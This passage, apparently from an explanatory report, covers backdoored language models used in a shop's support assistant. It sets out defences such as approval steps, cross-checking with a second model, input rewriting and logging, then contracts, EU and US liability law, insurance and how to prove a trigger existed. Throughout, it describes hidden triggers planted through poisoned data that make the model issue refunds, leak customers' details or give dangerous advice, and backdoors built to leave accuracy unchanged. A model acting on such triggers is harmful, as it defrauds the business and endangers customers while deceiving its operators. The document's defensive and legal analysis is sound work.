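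Approval is much weaker against a payload that looks normal, such as one bad line in an otherwise correct bug fix or private text encoded in the choice of words. If the trigger is based on someone's voice, the approver should confirm a payment through a separate channel, such as a call to a known number, because the transcript may be false.

An unrelated model from a second supplier can check more cases than people can. The shop could send it the same ticket and hold the reply if the two models differ on whether to issue a refund or whom to email. This helps most when the backdoor's trigger is an everyday word, date, topic or other circumstance that staff wouldn't find suspicious. Comparing actions is fairly easy, but comparing freely written emails is harder because even models without backdoors will word them differently.

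The second model must be unrelated to the first, because two companies may sell versions of the same open-weight model under different names, and several makers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages. Checking every ticket with a second model would roughly double the bill for running models and send customers' private messages to another company. If two clean models disagreed on 5% of tickets, staff would have 2,500 extra cases a month to review. The shop could save money by using the second model only when the first one proposes an action.

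Some defences disrupt the trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a classifier's answers over slightly randomised versions of an input can neutralise a backdoor that depends on a small change to that input. This needs only a few queries, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. The nearest equivalent for the shop is to have another model rewrite each email in plain language first, which takes an extra request and occasionally loses a detail.

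Logs don't prevent the first attack, but they can help the shop end it sooner. The shop should record each incoming message, the reply, any tool calls, the date, the host and the model version. It should keep these logs itself, because a dishonest provider could alter its own. Even complete logs kept by the shop won't include instructions that the provider or a router added after the request left the shop. The logs will also contain thousands of customers' messages, so the shop will have to protect them and eventually delete them.

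| Limit | Trigger sources it helps with most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool permissions and spending caps | Any source, when the payload is an action | Setting up the rules, and delays for unusual but honest requests |
| No secrets in the system prompt | The attacker, using the application | Almost none |
| Human approval of outward actions | Outside content, the end user's ordinary words, or a person's voice if the check uses a separate channel | Staff time, about 21 hours a month in the shop's case |
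| A second supplier's model | The end user's ordinary words, or a circumstance such as a date or topic | Up to twice the model bill, more false alarms and another company reading customers' messages |
| Rewriting incoming text | A secret phrase or writing style, from the attacker or outside content | An extra request for each message, and some lost detail |
| Logs | Any source, after the first harm | Storage, and the duty to protect private messages |

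## Deciding who pays: contracts, product liability and AI law

If the shop's limits fail and the backdoor issues refunds at the rates in the earlier example, the shop loses about £26,000 in a month. The attacker owes it that money, but the shop will probably never find them. Customers generally have no right to keep a mistaken payment, but chasing more than 1,200 of them for £20 each would cost the shop more than it recovered. The shop bears the loss unless a contract, a court or an insurer moves it to somebody else.

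### What the API contracts promise

The shop's contract is with the company that bills it, which may be the routing service rather than the host. The routing service and host are fictional, but the public terms of large providers show what a small customer usually has to accept. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's services agreement (published May 2025), and the *DeepSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026).

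| Provider | Warranty | Most the provider will pay | Exceptions to that limit | Claims it covers for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None on the service or its answers | Fees from the previous 12 months | Its indemnity | Intellectual property |
| OpenAI | The service matches its documentation | Fees from the previous 12 months | Its indemnity, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Intellectual property |
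| DeepSeek | None | Fees used up in the previous 12 months | None listed | None |

OpenAI has since revised its agreement, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated record of the text dated January 2026, shows the same 12-month limit and intellectual property cover.

Suppose the shop pays a penny in API fees for each of its 50,000 tickets a month, or £6,000 a year. If the contract caps the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, the provider would owe the shop at most £6,000, even if it accepted all the blame. If the attack came in the shop's second month as a customer, the cap would be about £500. The shop's losses can far exceed the cap because each mistaken refund costs £20, or 2,000 times the fee for the answer that caused it.

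All three contracts also rule out claims for lost profits, so the shop couldn't recover what it would have earned from customers who left. OpenAI's warranty gives a customer the strongest basis for a claim. If the documentation describes a model that follows its system prompt, a backdoor that overrides the prompt arguably breaks the warranty, though the 12-month limit would still apply.

An indemnity is a promise to pay when someone else makes a claim against the customer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities cover intellectual property claims, and Google Cloud describes its two generative AI indemnities in the same way. None of them covers a hidden trigger itself, so they would help only if the triggered output infringed someone's intellectual property, for example by reproducing a copyrighted article.

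Even then, the exclusions are broad. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the cover doesn't apply if the customer changed the output or combined it with another company's products. Google's cover requires paid use, according to a clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) listed only Google's own models for cover through its API, so an open-weight model altered by a stranger would not have qualified.

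The customer also indemnifies the provider. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer pays for third-party claims related to its applications. Suppose the assistant emails a stranger an order record containing the address of the woman whose brother bought her the shears, and she sues OpenAI. The shop might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages, although neither company planted the trigger. Anthropic's version covers claims related to the customer's inputs, which would include both the email containing the trigger and the order record. It excludes claims arising from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct or breach of the agreement.

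The woman never agreed to a 12-month limit, so it doesn't restrict what she can claim from a provider. But she also has no contract to rely on. xAI (2025) states that end users have no direct contract with it, and DeepSeek requires its customers to settle disputes with end users themselves.

DeepSeek's April 2026 terms also exclude liability for errors caused by hacking attacks or other events beyond its reasonable control. An English version of the terms (DeepSeek, 2025), still online in June 2026, has no such clause. The clause might protect DeepSeek if an intruder planted the backdoor, though a customer could argue that the security of its training system was within DeepSeek's control.

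A business can avoid the platform's terms by downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them itself, as Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025) points out. But if the model turned out to be backdoored, the business would be worse off, because it would have no provider to claim from, and a licence for the weights that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 excludes all liability. Customers who use OpenAI's beta services are in much the same position, because OpenAI accepts no liability for those services, according to ConductAtlas.

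These limits are much weaker if the provider planted the trigger itself. OpenAI's agreement lifts the cap for wilful misconduct. Anthropic's has no such exception, but California law governs its contracts with most customers outside Europe. The state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. China's Civil Code voids clauses that excuse a party for damaging the other's property deliberately or through gross negligence. To rely on any of these rules, the customer has to prove what the provider knew or intended.

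### What the shop could negotiate

A large customer can get the standard terms changed. In a 2024 version of its terms for US government buyers, OpenAI agreed that material policy updates would bind a customer only if the customer accepted them. The shop has no such influence over OpenAI, but it might have some over a small hosting company.

A warranty that the model contains no backdoor sounds attractive, but an honest host can't know that it's true. The shop would do better to ask for things the host can actually do:

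- name the exact model file, adapter and chat template, and give notice before changing them
- tell customers within two days of finding a backdoor
- keep a copy of the model and the relevant logs after a complaint
- drop the shop's duty to indemnify the host for harm that the model caused

None of these costs much. A higher cap for security failures, say £100,000, would be worth more to the shop, but the host would have to insure against it and would probably raise its prices.

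### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's Directive 2024/2853, injured people can claim compensation without having a contract or proving that anyone was careless. They have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It doesn't apply in Great Britain, so suppose the garden tool shop also has a branch in Ireland.

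Software is a product under the directive, even if people access it only over a network. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the shop could be the manufacturer of its assistant. The company that fine-tuned the model could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The host's position is less clear, but a digital service that a product needs to work can also be a component. Where several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies can't remove that right by contract.

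A company can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal contributed to the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. A court deciding whether a product was defective also has to consider any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety.

This favours victims of a backdoor, but only for certain losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data used for work. According to the preamble, purely financial losses and privacy violations don't give rise to liability by themselves.

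| Harm from the backdoor | Does the directive cover it? | Who else might pay |
|---|---|---|
| The shop issues unwanted refunds | No, the shop is a company and the loss is financial | The provider, up to the contractual limit |
| A shopper pays a thief through a malicious link | No, the loss is purely financial | The shopper's bank, or the shop if it was careless |
| The assistant leaks a woman's address | Not by itself | The shop, under data protection law |
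| A shopper follows dangerous advice about a hedge trimmer and loses a finger | Probably | The shop, if it was careless |
| An agent deletes somebody's family photos | Yes, if the loss has a financial cost | Whoever supplied the agent, if it was careless |

The hedge trimmer case is probable, not certain, because the preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip wasn't a defective product. The injured shopper would argue that the defect was in the software that produced the advice. That seems the better argument in a backdoor case, where the model gives bad advice because someone tampered with it, but no court has settled the question.

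The woman could claim compensation for the leaked address under the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers financial and non-financial damage. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled that fear of misuse can be damage that qualifies for compensation, and that the organisation in control of the data must prove its security was appropriate. In her case, that organisation is the shop. A provider that merely processes data for the shop is liable only if it broke its own duties under the regulation or acted outside the shop's lawful instructions.

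### How the directive eases proof, and where it leaves gaps

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

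These rules would help an injured shopper who can't inspect the weights. However, a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defence. A maker deceived by a data supplier might cite the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable, but that proof fits the case poorly because it concerns a dishonest trainer. Kaneko's work on data suppliers counts against the maker's defence, as does the possibility of finding the poison by reading the training data.

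Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds it into a commercial product, the company, not the developer, is liable for the software's defects. A hobbyist who republished a backdoored model would therefore owe nothing under the directive, and a business that used the model would bear the risk. It's less clear whether published weights count as open-source software when the training data is secret or the licence restricts their use. It's also unclear when a company that gives weights away to attract paying customers is acting commercially.

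The start date leaves another gap. A model in service before 9 December 2026 stays under the older rules, which didn't mention software, until a substantial modification makes it a new product. Companies and claimants will probably disagree about which updates are substantial.

EU member states had to write the product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's product liability act. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person can't use the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

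### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets rules for companies and lets regulators fine them, but it doesn't give a shopper a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The Act still affects who pays, because a breach of one of its safety rules could help a claimant prove a defect under the product liability rules.

Article 15(5) deals with backdoors most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, so the bank's loan model in Goldwasser and colleagues' example would qualify, but the shop's support assistant wouldn't.

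The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 25 can move the duties to a different company. The Act defines a "provider" as the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, so the term fits the maker better than the host. A business becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the shop used its rented model to rank job applicants, it could acquire the duty to guard against poisoning even though it can't see the weights. Article 25 would also require the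 shop's suppliers to agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. This requirement exempts free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act cover makers of general-purpose models and have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, makers must give technical documentation to businesses that build on their model and publish a summary of its training data. The summary is too general to reveal 250 poisoned documents. Makers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

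Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Their makers must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The article does not mention hidden triggers, but any sensible reading of the security duty covers them.

Probably neither article would apply to the company that fine-tuned the shop's model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

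### Claims in the United States

An American shop would face the same 12-month limit under its contract. If it sued for negligence instead, it would face the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. The rule varies between states, but it usually excludes losses like the £26,000 in unwanted refunds.

A provider could also argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the harm. That defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and each published demonstration of a backdoor that is cheap to plant makes it harder for a provider to claim that it wasn't.

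Product liability traditionally applied to physical objects, and courts disagree about whether it covers software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her claims about defects in the app's design proceed, along with a claim against Google as the supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling. Because the case concerned a death, it is little help to a business that has only lost money.

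California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had made a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal, suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a refund. The airline lost in 2024 and had to pay the passenger about C$800.

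AB 316 will probably make little difference to a backdoor case. A deceived provider would blame the attacker rather than the AI, and the law still lets the provider dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault.

No court seems to have ruled yet on a deliberately backdoored language model. The closest comparison may be Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the faulty security update that grounded flights in July 2024. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. A deliberately planted fault could surely lead to a similar dispute over a liability cap. But Delta knew which update had failed, and CrowdStrike admitted it, whereas the victim of a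 backdoor may struggle to show what caused the harm.

### Whether insurance fills the gap

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for management and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Both exclusions are worded broadly enough to apply to backdoors without naming them.

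A general liability policy wouldn't have paid for the shop's refunds in any case, because it covers claims that other people make against the shop. Cyber insurance is more likely to cover them. Since 2024, Coalition, a specialist cyber insurer, has offered an addition to its policies that covers certain security failures caused by AI. The shop would still have to show that somebody had breached its security, and an insurer could argue that there was no breach because the assistant issued the refunds using permissions the shop had given it.

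Some newer insurance policies pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla, for example, began selling one through Lloyd's of London in 2025. A policy based on average accuracy suits a model that gradually gets worse, but not a backdoor designed to leave accuracy unchanged. If 40 of 50,000 tickets contain the trigger and nothing else activates the backdoor, it can affect at most 0.08% of answers.

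Before renewing a policy, the shop should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers unauthorised payments and data leaks caused by a tampered model that a supplier runs. If the answer is vague, the shop has good reason to ask for different wording.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Where the rules leave a choice, one way to assign the loss is to ask who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). American courts use a related test for carelessness, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

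$$B < P \cdot L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss.

By this test, there is a good case for leaving the refund loss with the integrator. Suppose a developer needs one day, at £400, to limit automatic refunds to £200 a day. The limit would save about £20,000 in the month of an attack, so it's worth adding if the chance of such an attack is above 2%. Since it also protects against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, the chance of needing it is higher than the chance of a backdoor alone.

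But if 1,000 shops use the model, their precautions cost £400,000 in total, and each shop still loses £6,000 when an attack succeeds. If the maker could keep the trigger out by spending £100,000 on vetting data and controlling access, that would be cheaper than the shops' precautions once the model had more than 250 customers. Holding the maker liable would also give it a reason to look for backdoors. However, vetting may fail, since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a small or anonymous maker may have no money to pay damages.

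The provider is easier to find and usually has enough money to pay damages. It is also better placed than the shop to detect a backdoor. But a provider that earns a penny per answer can't insure every customer's refunds at that price. If it had to pay for everything, it might stop hosting models from small makers or demand control over its customers' tools, and integrators would have less reason to set sensible limits.

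Distribution hubs such as Hugging Face could protect many providers with a single scan, but they host more than a million models, mostly for free. A false-alarm rate of just 1% would mean wrongly flagging about 10,000 models. A hub threatened with large claims might close to unknown publishers, who could move to sites with no checks. A more reasonable rule would require hubs to verify who is using a well-known company's name and to keep withdrawn files and upload records for investigators.

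The most convincing arrangement splits the loss. The integrator would pay for the part that ordinary limits on permissions and spending would have prevented. The provider would pay for the rest and could recover it from the model's maker or republisher. This gives each company a reason to take the precautions that only it can take, but the provider's share would still depend on proof of a backdoor.

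### Proving that a trigger existed

While the suspect model is still running, the shop can collect fairly strong evidence. It could turn off the refund tool and resend the 40 tickets it suspects, along with 40 ordinary ones. At the rates in BadStyle's test, the model would produce the payload for about 39 of the suspect tickets and one of the ordinary ones. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, and civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

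The result could help narrow down where the trigger was planted, but it wouldn't show who planted it. If the official release behaves normally on another host, suspicion falls on the first host or whoever supplied its copy. If both copies misbehave, the backdoor probably came from the maker, its data or an intruder in the maker's systems. The shop's routing service makes this comparison difficult unless the logs record which host answered each ticket.

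How much intent matters depends on the kind of claim. An injured shopper suing under the EU directive has to prove a defect, but not that anyone intended it. A model that writes worse code whenever a prompt mentions Tibet could be defective even if, as CrowdStrike suspected of DeepSeek-R1, nobody designed it to do so. A customer seeking damages above a contractual cap may have to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, using training records and internal messages that only the maker or provider has.

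The evidence can also disappear quickly. If the host replaces the model, the shop has nothing left to test. The shop should write to the host on the day it suspects a trigger, asking it to take the model out of service but keep the exact file, the chat template, any adapter and the logs. In an American lawsuit, a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a claim. A dated letter makes it much harder for the host to say it didn't expect one.
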